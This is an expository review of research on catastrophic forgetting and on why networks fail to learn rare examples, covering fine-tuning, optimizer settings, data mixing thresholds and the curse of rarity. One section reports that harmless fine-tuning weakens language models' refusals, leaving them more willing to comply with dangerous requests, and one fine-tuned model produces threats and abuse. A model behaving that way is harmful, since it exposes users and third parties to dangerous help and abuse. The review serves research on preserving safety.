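The losses also vary by subject. Through instruction tuning, the largest Qwen2.5 model lost 4.5% of the maths questions and gained 15.9%, but it lost 15.3% of the general knowledge questions and gained 7.7%. Through continued pretraining on maths, Qwen2.5 Math lost 20.0% of the questions on history, law and similar subjects and gained only 1.6%.

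In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) found losses that average accuracy did not show. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 medical questions and tested it on four other tasks. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, but 3.56% of the answers changed from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Some of these changes were presumably due to chance. The average would have been the same even if one of the lost answers had been the only one about a dangerous drug interaction.

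### Lost, or only hidden

Part of this measured forgetting reflects the format of the answers more than lost knowledge. After continued pretraining on code, a model might answer a question about a US president and then run on into lines of code, so the scoring program could not reliably find the answer. When Harmon and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt to show the expected format, they measured much less forgetting.

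Researchers call forgetting spurious when the knowledge is still in the weights but the model no longer expresses it. One sign is that the model relearns old material faster than it learns equally hard new problems, an effect called savings that Hetherington and Seidenberg measured. Another is that a different prompt brings the answer back without giving it away. A small edit to the weights that restores the old answers is also evidence, provided that the edit contains no information about those answers and a random edit of the same size does not restore them.

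Not every repair meets this standard. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached small correcting networks to fine-tuned models and brought their average score on general tests back to 93.4% of the original models' score. This recovery is useful, but it is weak evidence that the abilities had survived, because the team trained the system that produces the corrections on labelled examples of general tasks, which may have supplied some of the recovered ability.

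Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, have stronger evidence. They trained a small language model on invented biographies, with facts such as a person's home town. The people formed two groups, A and B, whose answers came from lists with no entries in common. Once the model could recall all the facts, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. Part of it then came back without any further training on A, but it later declined slowly and did not recover.

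The explanation starts from the interference formula for the linear unit, in which the disturbance to an old answer depends on the dot product of the old and new inputs. Questions about home towns all have the same form, so their inputs share a component, with a strength of α. The parts specific to each person hardly overlap. The dot product of any old input with any new one is therefore close to α, and the hidden state h of each old fact moves at a rate of roughly

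dh/dt ≈ −α × (average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their hidden states)

The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move together in a direction that favours B's list. The differences between them remain, but the model now answers questions about group A with towns from the wrong list.

Recovery depends on normalization, a step in language models that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. If the part that identifies a fact has length 1, and a shared shift at right angles to it grows to length 3, the identifying part shrinks to 1/√10, or about 32% of the total. The size s of the shift grows or shrinks according to the sign of

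σ × g_shared − s × g_individual

where σ is the length of the identifying part, and the two g's measure how far the shared and identifying parts favour the correct answers to the new facts. At first the identifying parts of the new facts point to wrong answers, so g_individual is negative and the shift grows. Once the model has moved to the right list, g_shared is close to zero. When the model then learns the individual facts, g_individual turns positive and the shift shrinks, which uncovers the old facts as well. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate, and these cause the slow final decline.

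Palit and colleagues then tested the pretrained one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 on real facts that it had recalled correctly. Fine-tuning on invented people with random employers and cities produced the same collapse and recovery. Fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers also reduced recall, which never recovered by itself. Their explanation is that a car's name hints at a carmaker, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts and training never reverses it.

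The weights still held most of the missing facts. When Palit and colleagues removed the single largest direction from the change in each weight matrix, most of the lost recall returned with both kinds of new data. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Removing the largest direction added none of the old answers, so they must already have been in the weights.

This evidence comes from one fairly small model and covers only the recall of facts, which is a narrow skill. Most fine-tuning data probably resemble the products more than the invented people, because the subject of a request usually gives some clue to the answer. If so, hidden knowledge will often stay hidden until someone looks for it.

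### Words that the new data leave out

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) looked for the part of the network where forgetting happens. They continued pretraining several models on Korean text and measured how much the loss rose on English and code. Then they repeated the training with one group of weights frozen at a time. If freezing a group reduced forgetting, changes in that group had contributed to it.

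The group of weights that mattered most was in the last layer, which holds a list of weights, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its output embedding and the hidden state h, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Freezing the output embedding weights with the smallest typical gradients, which belong mostly to tokens rare in the new corpus, removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, and the models learned Korean as well as they did without freezing. Freezing an equal number of weights in the body of the network removed at most 12%.

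The gradient explains why these embeddings move. For token t, with probability p_t, it is

(p_t − 1) × h if t is the token that comes next, and p_t × h if it is not

Each training step subtracts the gradient, which raises the score of the token that comes next in that context and lowers the score of every other token. Every step therefore lowers the score of a token that never appears in the new corpus. Each decrease is tiny because the token's probability, p_t, is tiny, but no step raises the score.

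Under plain gradient descent they would hardly matter. But developers usually train language models with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step for each weight to the usual size of its gradient:

step = −γ × m/(√v + ε)

Here γ is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, √v is its typical size, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient keeps the same sign, m and √v are about equal in size, and the weight changes by nearly γ even when the gradient is small.

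Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings only. A weight with a typical gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ takes 83% of a full step at the usual ε and 0.05% at the new one. The change removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of the forgetting in seven settings, with models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The models generally learned Korean as well as they did with the usual ε, within the normal variation between runs. However, in two of six runs with the 410-million-parameter model, the change removed little of the forgetting and the model learned less Korean.

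How much a model forgot depended on the vocabulary of the new corpus. Han and colleagues count a token as underexposed if it appears fewer than 1,000 times there. They then work out how often such a token is the correct next one in the old kinds of text. For the 410-million model, the share was 33.9% with a new corpus of maths, 55.9% with code and 63.2% with Korean. The loss on old text rose by 0.043, 0.080 and 0.657 respectively. A rise of 0.657 means that the model now gives the correct next token, on a geometric average, only about 52% of its former probability. (The learning rate also varied between these runs, which may explain part of the difference.)

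The effect is much smaller when the new data contain no new vocabulary. The change to ε reduced forgetting by 6% to 15% with English instructions, compared with 30% to 43% with Korean instructions.

The tokens at risk are those that are rare in the new corpus, even if they were common in the old one. A word that is rare everywhere is almost certain to be among them. Suppose the name of an antidote makes up one token in a million. A pretraining corpus of a trillion tokens contains it a million times, but a new corpus of 40 million tokens, the size Han and colleagues used for Korean, contains it about 40 times. At nearly all the other positions, training lowers its score.

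This argument has limits. Tokenizers often split rare names into common tokens, and common words can describe a rare situation, such as a child stepping into the road. Han and colleagues measured average loss on broad bodies of text, so nobody has yet shown that this drift harms rare topics more than common ones.

Han and colleagues also tried to undo the drift after training, but the best edit recovered only 4.6% of the forgetting. This counts against the idea that most forgetting is spurious. Han and colleagues attribute the failure to other adjustments in the same embeddings, which partly compensate for the drift and have nothing to offset once it is removed. Palit and colleagues edited the inner layers instead and tested factual recall rather than the loss on whole texts, so both results may be right. The failure of one family of edits also doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

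### Spare capacity and smaller steps

A model may also forget because it has no spare capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that language models can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained one model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they penalized changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

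These models are tiny, but the problem could affect much larger ones. Developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run. If such a model has to overwrite something to learn a new task, it could plausibly overwrite material it rarely uses, though Marek and colleagues did not test this.

In 2022 Ramasesh and colleagues found that larger pretrained networks forgot less, in tests of models with up to about 100 million parameters. Luo and colleagues later reported the opposite for language models with 1 to 7 billion. Most of the newer evidence supports the first finding. Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. In the study by Harmon and colleagues, instruction tuning made the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lose about 17% of what it could lose, and the 32-billion-parameter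 version 9%.

The large models may seem robust partly because they received little new data for their size. The two largest models in the Korean experiments forgot little at first, but their loss on old text kept rising. For the model with 6.9 billion parameters, that loss had risen by 0.238 after 40 million tokens and by 0.305 after 160 million.

The learning rate affects forgetting in models of every size. Cho and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 examples of a Chinese task that required identifying the position a text takes. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, accuracy on the new task rose by 12.0 percentage points, and the model kept 97.0% of its correct answers on other tasks. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, the gain was 9.7 points and the model kept 82.2%. At 10⁻⁵, it got worse at the new task and kept only 32.9%. Each figure is an average of two runs. Results between the extremes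 were erratic, but the model lost more of its old answers with each increase in the learning rate.

French's network, by contrast, forgot its twelve patterns at every learning rate. His new pairs conflicted with the old patterns, so perhaps no nearby set of weights could handle both. When a nearby solution does exist, small steps are more likely to lead to it, but they take longer. Marek and colleagues found that the number of steps needed is inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the benefit of lowering the rate further shrinks.

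### Learning from a teacher or from its own answers

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on maths, science questions and using software tools, with dozens of different settings. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had preserved more of the model's other abilities. The model's scores on unrelated tests hardly changed under reinforcement learning, but they fell as supervised fine-tuning improved its performance on the new task.

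The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average over prompts x of { Σ_y p_before(y|x) × log [p_before(y|x)/p_after(y|x)] }

A measure of how much the probabilities of a model's answers changed, which is zero if they all stayed the same, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the image network, even when they accounted for each weight's importance in the way elastic weight consolidation does.

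Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because it starts from answers that the model already gives. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 30% and 10%, and all other answers are wrong. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning raises these to 75% and 25%, keeping their ratio the same. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it ends at the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. (The proof uses the KL divergence with "before" and "after" swapped, which predicted forgetting nearly as well.) A teacher who always gives the second answer would move the model to 0% and 100%, which is also always correct but much further from where the model began.

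Forgetting can be reduced without a reward. In the image network, supervised training on labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Correct demonstrations can also do damage through the teacher's style. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows in a simple linear model that training also fits this style, which can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits intact, but the model learned the new task more slowly. The paper also found that KL divergence alone did not fully predict forgetting.

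Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that training settings cause much of the forgetting. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 percentage points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on earlier abilities. Choosing settings by the new-task score alone would therefore have led to more forgetting. In another test, well-tuned supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no forgetting. Results were similar with 14 billion parameters.

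Even with careful tuning, supervised fine-tuning sometimes caused more forgetting than training on the model's own outputs. In a comparison using US bar exam questions, supervised fine-tuning lowered earlier ability by 9.9 points, while a method that trains on the model's own outputs lowered it by 5.4 and also led to more learning. Training on a model's own answers therefore seems safer over a wider range of settings, but supervised training with gentle settings often does nearly as well. Both comparisons use average scores, so they don't show whether a model will keep a particular rare response.

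### Refusals after harmless fine-tuning

For a chatbot, a request for help with something dangerous is a rare but critical case. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but a company that later fine-tunes the model for its own purposes may use data that contains none of them, so that the right response to every prompt is to help. Such data resembles the 39,000 batches of driving in which no child steps out.

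Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a language model's refusals. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models were fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and then given dangerous requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of their answers averaged 0.300 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.204 for the one with 14 billion and 0.224 for the one with 32 billion, all substantially higher than before fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school maths also substantially weakened safety in two models, though less than harmful training data did.

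The models may still recognize the danger. *DataShield* (2026) found that after fine-tuning on harmless data, an 8-billion-parameter model's internal activity still clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the model was more inclined to comply. This looks more like spurious forgetting than erasure. Perhaps training on helpful answers moves the responses to all prompts towards compliance, much as the new facts moved all the old ones towards B's list. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that a small edit made without any examples of refusals restores the refusals.

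Gentler training may prevent some of the damage. Joshi and colleagues included refusals among the earlier abilities they measured, and their better settings preserved the average across all of them. Most of the losses they found were in tasks where the model writes its own text, which include refusals, rather than tasks where it picks from fixed answers.

The refusal rate alone is a poor measure of the harm. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with dangerous requests more often than they gave harmful answers, because some of their answers were safe. A high refusal rate can also understate the harm, because a model may still do harm with the few dangerous requests it answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini that, after fine-tuning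 on harmless instructions, produced threats and abuse that the original had not.

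## Why shuffled data can leave rare material unlearned

Shuffling spreads rare examples throughout training, so a network keeps returning to them. But even many exposures, meaning uses of an example or of a fact it contains, may not be enough for the network to learn. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found language models that learned almost nothing from thousands of exposures.

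In one experiment, researchers invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. They picked the details at random, so a model could answer reliably only by storing them, and they varied the wording and order of the sentences at every exposure. They mixed the biographies with ordinary web text and trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checking whether it produced exactly the right answer.

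The mixing ratio, r, is the share of the training text that comes from the biographies. These are the results for models with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies in the mixture:

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.30 | 7.3 |
| 0.35 | 27.5 |
| 0.40 | 40.4 |
| 0.45 | 58.1 |

Even when biographies made up a fifth of the text, the model did no better than random guessing, which would score 0.44%. Gu and colleagues then trained a model at this ratio for 16 times as long, until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero.

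In another comparison, three models were trained on the biographies the same number of times and differed only in how much web text was mixed in. Training ran for 64 billion tokens at a biography ratio of 0.2, 32 billion at 0.4 and 16 billion at 0.8. Accuracy was 0.5%, 39.7% and 87.1%, respectively.

The model at 0.2 had enough room. Judging by the odds of guessing each answer, storing a person's city, university, major and employer takes about 31 bits, or 10 million bits for everyone. Birth dates add perhaps 5 million. A model of this size can hold about 140 million bits at 2 bits per parameter, the low end of the estimates that Marek and colleagues cite.

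Larger models also had thresholds. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and jumped to about 80% at 0.4. The pattern recurred at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, though in much shorter runs with far fewer biographies. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold when they mixed in exercises on finding the largest of 30 numbers instead of facts. Above it, a 70-million-parameter model reached 60% accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists, so the model must have learned a procedure.

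It is less clear whether the threshold is absolute. As the ratio fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to 1/r, as it would if every exposure helped equally. Below 0.4 it grew much faster, perhaps exponentially. A model below the threshold might therefore still learn, but only after an impractically long time.

### Where the next unit of capacity goes

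Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by comparing training to packing a knapsack. If you can take any fraction of each item, the best way to fill the knapsack is to start with whatever has the most value per unit of space. Here the knapsack is the model's capacity, M, and the value is the reduction in average loss. They assume that training makes the best use of the capacity.

Suppose the model spends m₁ units on the facts and m₂ on the web text:

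average loss = r × L_facts(m₁) + (1 − r) × L_web(m₂), where m₁ + m₂ = M

If each fact has a probability p of coming up in a draw from the biographies, every unit spent on facts lowers L_facts by p until the model has stored them all. Web text is different. It contains some very common patterns and an endless supply of rarer ones, so the gains shrink. Gu and colleagues assume that its loss falls as a power of the capacity spent on it, L_web = C + A × m₂^(−α), as it roughly does in practice. One more unit of capacity then lowers the average loss by

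r × p if it goes to the facts

(1 − r) × A × α × m₂^(−α−1) if it goes to the web text

The first amount is constant and the second falls as m₂ grows. Capacity therefore goes to the web text until the two are equal, which happens at

m* = [(1 − r) × A × α / (r × p)]^(1/(α+1))

A model with less capacity than m* uses none of it for the facts. A larger model uses all its capacity beyond m* for the facts until it has stored them all, which is why learning them starts so abruptly at m*. Any capacity left after that goes to the web text.

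Suppose a model has 100 units of capacity, A is 10 and α is 0.5, and a source contains 50 equally common facts that need one unit each, so p is 1/50, or 0.02. At a mixing ratio of 0.1, using a unit for facts lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Even the hundredth unit used for web text lowers it by more, 0.9 × 5/100^1.5 = 0.0045, so the model learns none of the facts, although all 50 would fit. At a ratio of 0.2, the two reductions are equal, at 0.004. Above that, the model learns 17 facts at a ratio of 0.25, 30 at 0.3 and 48 at 0.4. If the ratio stays at 0.1 and the model grows instead, it learns no facts up to about 172 units and all 50 by 222.

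The formula includes frequency but not the number of exposures, which fits the failure of the longer training run. Like an ordinary loss function, it also has no term for harm.

The formula probably overstates the risk that a model won't learn to handle a child in the road, because it assumes that the two sources share no information. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) also treats training as capacity allocation, but assumes that different kinds of data share their most common skills and differ in the rare ones. Under that assumption, only the skills specific to a child running into the road would have to compete for capacity.

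For small mixing ratios, where 1 − r is close to 1, the formula gives a power law for the critical ratio:

r_critical ∝ 1/(p × M^(α+1))

Since r × p is the frequency of a single fact in the whole mixture, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact should be proportional to 1/M^(α+1). To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and looked for the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, while the theory predicted 1.283 based on how quickly the loss on web text fell as models grew. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

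### Fewer facts or shorter ones

Raising the mixing ratio can reduce a model's general performance. At a ratio of 0.3, a 410-million-parameter model scored 2.09 percentage points lower on general tests than one trained on web text alone, and it had still learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. Gu and colleagues therefore looked for ways to make each fact appear more often while keeping the ratio fixed.

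One remedy was to discard some of the biographies at random. At a ratio of 0.2, the model scored 0.4% with the full set, 23.5% with a quarter of the biographies, 37.5% with half, and 39.8% with 56.25%, but only 1.2% with 62.5%. These appear to be percentages of the full set, so the model trained on a quarter had learned nearly all of those biographies. The same happens in the worked example. At a ratio of 0.1, dropping 35 of the 50 facts raises p from 1/50 to 1/15, and the model learns all 15 that remain.

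The other remedy was to add short versions of the facts. Gu and colleagues took Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and reduced each to a line giving a name, birth date and occupation. At a fixed ratio of 0.1, adding lines equal to 10% of the original text quadrupled the number of facts that a 410-million-parameter model learned, and adding 30% multiplied it by 20. Discarding half of the biographies without adding any short lines also quadrupled the number of facts learned.

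Discarding examples at random is a poor choice if each one shows a different danger. Engineers would do better to discard examples that can safely go unlearned. Shortening examples instead keeps all the facts, but this is easier with text than with camera images, where it is often unclear what could be left out.

### When the common rule becomes more common

A rare case may also suffer when a common case takes a larger share of the data, even if the rare case's own frequency stays the same. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with TailWorld, a test built for world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop. In each simulated scene, two objects collide. The objects always look the same, but their bounciness and relative mass vary, and each combination is called a "rule".

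A model first gets a video of a collision that demonstrates the current rule. It then gets half a second of a new scene and has to predict the next five seconds. The clip ends before any collision reveals the rule, so the model has to use the demonstration. Xiao and colleagues compare its prediction with two futures, one under the demonstrated rule and the other under a rule that was common in training. A prediction closer to the second future is biased towards the common rule.

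The rare rule always makes up 5% of the training draws. The common rule is 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent, so its share is 5%, 20% or 80%. As that share grows, the share left for the remaining rules falls from 90% to 15%. This makes the training data less varied, which could have an effect of its own.

Xiao and colleagues plot trajectories in which the demonstration shows a rare rule. After the collision, MaNGO, an earlier method, follows the common rule's path more closely than the true one, while their own method, RIFT, stays close to the true path. The plots show that a bias toward the common rule can occur, but they don't measure its average size.

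RIFT also had the lowest average position errors over the test tasks, 0.090 metres in two dimensions and 0.099 in three, compared with about 0.177 in both for the best earlier methods. Two large pretrained video models had errors from 0.44 to 0.69, though Xiao and colleagues had not trained them on these scenes. *TAILOR* (2026) found that current world models do worse on unconventional physical interactions than on regular ones. None of these averages isolates the effect of how often a rule appeared in training.

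RIFT represents a rule as a list of numbers, z, and predicts the objects' next positions from the last two:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + b + A × z

The first two terms continue the motion at constant speed. The network calculates the corrections b and A from the current state of the scene, and only A × z depends on the rule. RIFT also keeps a reference list for each training environment. For each reference e, it calculates a cost, E_e, which is high if the rule explains the demonstration badly or needs a large adjustment to explain it. It then picks the reference with the lowest value of

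E_e − τ × log n_e

where n_e is the number of training exposures to that environment and τ sets how much frequency counts. A rare rule beats a common one if its cost is lower by more than τ × log(n_common/n_rare). With a ratio of 16 and τ = 1, the rare rule needs an advantage of 2.77. With τ = 0.5 it needs 1.39, and with τ = 0 frequency has no influence. Engineers can change τ without retraining the network.

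Some preference for the common rule is reasonable when the demonstration is ambiguous, because the common rule is more often right. It is less reasonable if a mistake about the rare rule is much more harmful. The setting of τ mattered less when the demonstration was longer, and RIFT's errors were high when there was no demonstration.

In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the biographies below the threshold left almost no trace in the models' answers. A biased world model, by contrast, might have learned the rare rule and still favour the common one. RIFT's results show that 5% of the draws can be enough to learn such a rule, though that is 500 times the frequency of the child in the road. They don't show whether MaNGO had learned its rare rule.

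### Good learners memorize rare examples

An influential theory seems to contradict the idea that networks neglect rare material. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that a learner has to memorize rare examples to get close to the lowest possible error. He models data as a mixture of many small groups, such as birds of one species photographed from one angle. Some groups appear only once among the n training examples. If such a group makes up about 1/n of all cases, memorizing its one example helps with later cases. If the group is far rarer, memorizing the example is practically useless. The learner can't tell from a single example which kind of group it came from, so it has to memorize examples of both kinds.

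Each such example that the learner fails to fit adds at least this much to its expected error:

average of [a² × (1 − a)^(n−1)] / average of [a × (1 − a)^(n−1)]

Here a is the frequency of a group, and the averages run over all groups. The ratio is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Failing to fit an example that is the only one from its group adds about 0.47/n to the error rate. Such examples make up 17% of the data, so a learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the minimum.

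*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) provides good evidence that image networks do memorize. Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random subsets of the data to compare results with and without each image. For about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, a network was much more likely to give the right label if it had trained on that image. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an equal number of random images. Accuracy on each of 1,298 test images depended significantly on one particular training image.

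A network can still neglect rare cases, because Feldman's theorem describes what a learner must do to be nearly optimal, and a particular network may fall short. Image networks often have more weights than there are training images, so they have room to memorize. The small language models had limited capacity for a practically endless supply of web text. Feldman also calculates the effect of limiting memorization, for instance by compressing a network. In one case, a large population supplies 50,000 training examples and a small one 10,000. Limiting memorization by half adds 1.5 percentage points of error in the large population and 3.5 in the small one.

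Feldman's theory also measures success by average error. A group far rarer than 1/n barely affects the average, so he counts it as an outlier that is useful to memorize only because it might turn out to be more common. For a rare critical case, that judgement could be badly wrong. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) narrows Feldman's claim, finding that optimal error does not require memorizing rare noisy examples.

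### What skewed data can teach

Skewed data can have benefits. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) found that large numbers of rare classes make a network more likely to learn from context, using examples in its current input without changing its weights. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters followed by a ninth to label. In most sequences, the ninth character's class had already appeared three times, so the network could either copy the label from those examples or use one stored in its weights.

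With 1,600 classes instead of 100, each class was rarer, and the networks got better at learning from context and worse at storing labels. With 12,800 equally common classes, they learned only from context. Chan and colleagues then made some classes more common than others, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank^s. At s = 1, which is close to the distribution of words in many languages, the networks stored the labels of the ten most common classes and could also use context for new classes.

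But the networks had not stored the rare classes. Without examples in the context, accuracy on all but the ten most common classes was at chance for every degree of skew. So these experiments are evidence both that skewed data has a benefit and that rare material is neglected. Learning from context can make up for the neglect if the input contains the missing information, as when a doctor pastes a drug's warnings into a prompt. It is unlikely to help a self-driving car when a child runs into the road and the car's recent input includes no similar example.

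The benefit may not last either. Chan and colleagues stopped after 500,000 training steps. When *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained networks for much longer, they gradually stopped learning from context and relied on labels stored in their weights, even though the training loss kept falling. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) found that the ability weakened but did not disappear after millions of steps, and suggested that the outcome depends on how difficult each way of learning is. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), the networks ended up combining the labels in the context with information in the weights.

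### Larger models move the threshold

Larger models can learn rarer material, but there is no sign that they remove the threshold. Gu and colleagues also tested existing models from the Llama 2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families on 14,000 factual questions. They used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact appears in training data. The popularity a fact needed for a model to learn it fell roughly as a power of model size, at a different rate in each family.

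In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a simple linear network that learns several tasks at once. Each task consists of features, and a feature's value is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength. A network with N hidden units keeps the N most valuable features, however long it trains. Adding a unit lets it keep the next most valuable feature as well.

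They also trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with invented tasks, such as comparing symbols according to a hidden order. The frequency of these tasks ranged from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. The larger models learned much rarer versions of the tasks than the smaller ones did, and could solve new examples of them.

Huang and colleagues tracked the rare task between exposures in the simple network. A small network made some progress each time the task came up, but updates for the common tasks then erased that progress. A large network had already learned the common tasks well, so their updates were weak and progress on the rare task built up. A network can therefore fail to learn a rare task because it repeatedly forgets the little it has learned.

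*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) attributes the threshold to stability rather than capacity. In Dong's account, a skill with several parts is useless until all of them are in place, and training on other material breaks up a half-built skill unless the relevant examples are frequent enough. He first trained small networks with examples of a skill making up 25% of the training data, then reduced that share. All eight networks kept the skill at 2%, five at 0.5%, two at 0.1%, and none at 0%.

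Dong also found that the threshold depends on what the rest of the data contain. There was no threshold when the rest was random symbols or a single competing skill that the network quickly mastered. A threshold appeared only when the network could always learn more from the other material. He presents this as evidence for his account, but the same result follows from the knapsack account, because capacity used on random symbols or on a skill already mastered would not lower the loss.

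In Dong's experiments with language models, the share needed to learn to continue repeated sequences fell from 0.27 at 70 million parameters to about 0.17 at 410 million. In both accounts, larger models can learn rarer things, but the required size can rise steeply. If the exponent Gu and colleagues measured held over a much wider range, learning a fact a thousand times as rare would take a model about 400 times as large. Huang and colleagues suggest that training on a rare task more often may be more efficient than building a larger model.

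## Weak and intermittent training signals from rare examples

Even a network with plenty of spare capacity can be slow to learn a rare case. Each training step follows the average gradient of a batch, and a rare example is usually missing from the batch or makes up a tiny part of it.

Take a weight that matters only when a child is in the road. Suppose its gradient is g on scenes with a child and 0 on all others, and that a fraction p of the scenes contain a child. For a scene drawn at random,

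mean gradient = p × g

standard deviation = √(p × (1 − p)) × g ≈ √p × g

The mean is the signal the network should follow, and the standard deviation measures the noise around it. As p falls, the signal shrinks faster than the noise. Averaging over n scenes leaves the mean unchanged and divides the standard deviation by √n, so

signal / noise ≈ √(n × p)

The number of scenes needed to reach any given ratio therefore grows as 1/p.

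If a child appears in one scene out of 10,000, the mean is 0.0001 g and the standard deviation is 0.01 g, a hundred times as large. In a batch of 256 scenes, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.16. The signal equals the noise at 10,000 scenes and is ten times as large at a million. For something present in half of all scenes, a single batch of 256 gives a ratio of 16.

This calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that ordinary scenes have no effect on the weight. Suppose they push it up or down at random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The number of scenes at which signal equals noise is then about

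n ≈ 1/p + (s/g)²/p²

If s is only 1% of g, the number of scenes required doubles to 20,000. If s equals g, it rises to about 100 million, ten times the number in the data set.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, named this problem the curse of rarity. They use the term for cases where the events of interest are so improbable, among so many variables, that most available data contain very little information about them. They argue that this matters more than whether the distribution of events has a long tail.

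Their theorem divides the data into normal events and rare, safety-critical ones, and assumes that the gradients of the normal events average zero. It then compares the usual estimate of the gradient with one that sets the gradient of every normal event to zero. Both have the same mean. If squared gradients are typically as large for normal events as for rare ones, the variance of the usual estimate is at least 10^r times as large, where

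r = −log₁₀ p

When p is one in 10,000, r is 4 and the factor is 10,000. This is the case above in which s equals g, and removing the noise from ordinary scenes reduces the number of scenes needed from about 1/p² to 1/p. Liu and Feng write that the variance can grow exponentially with rarity because they define rarity as a logarithm. In terms of p, the variance grows as 1/p.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. Liu and Feng expect squared gradients to be similar at the start of training, when the weights are random. But the network hasn't learned ordinary driving yet, so the gradients of ordinary scenes do not average zero. Later in training, these gradients average closer to zero, but they also get smaller. Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly. Their main example fits the theory better than driving does. In it, a model learns to control the surrounding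 traffic to test a self-driving car, and it learns almost nothing about creating danger from uneventful moments.

Engineers also have to decide which events count as rare and critical. In an earlier version, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng point out that the data need both crashes and near misses, so that training includes successes as well as failures. A safer car also gets into fewer critical situations, which leaves less to learn from.

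Noise alone does not prevent learning, because the random parts of the updates cancel over many steps while the signal adds up. A low learning rate therefore has much the same effect as a larger batch, but it also makes the network learn everything more slowly.

### Slow learning without any noise

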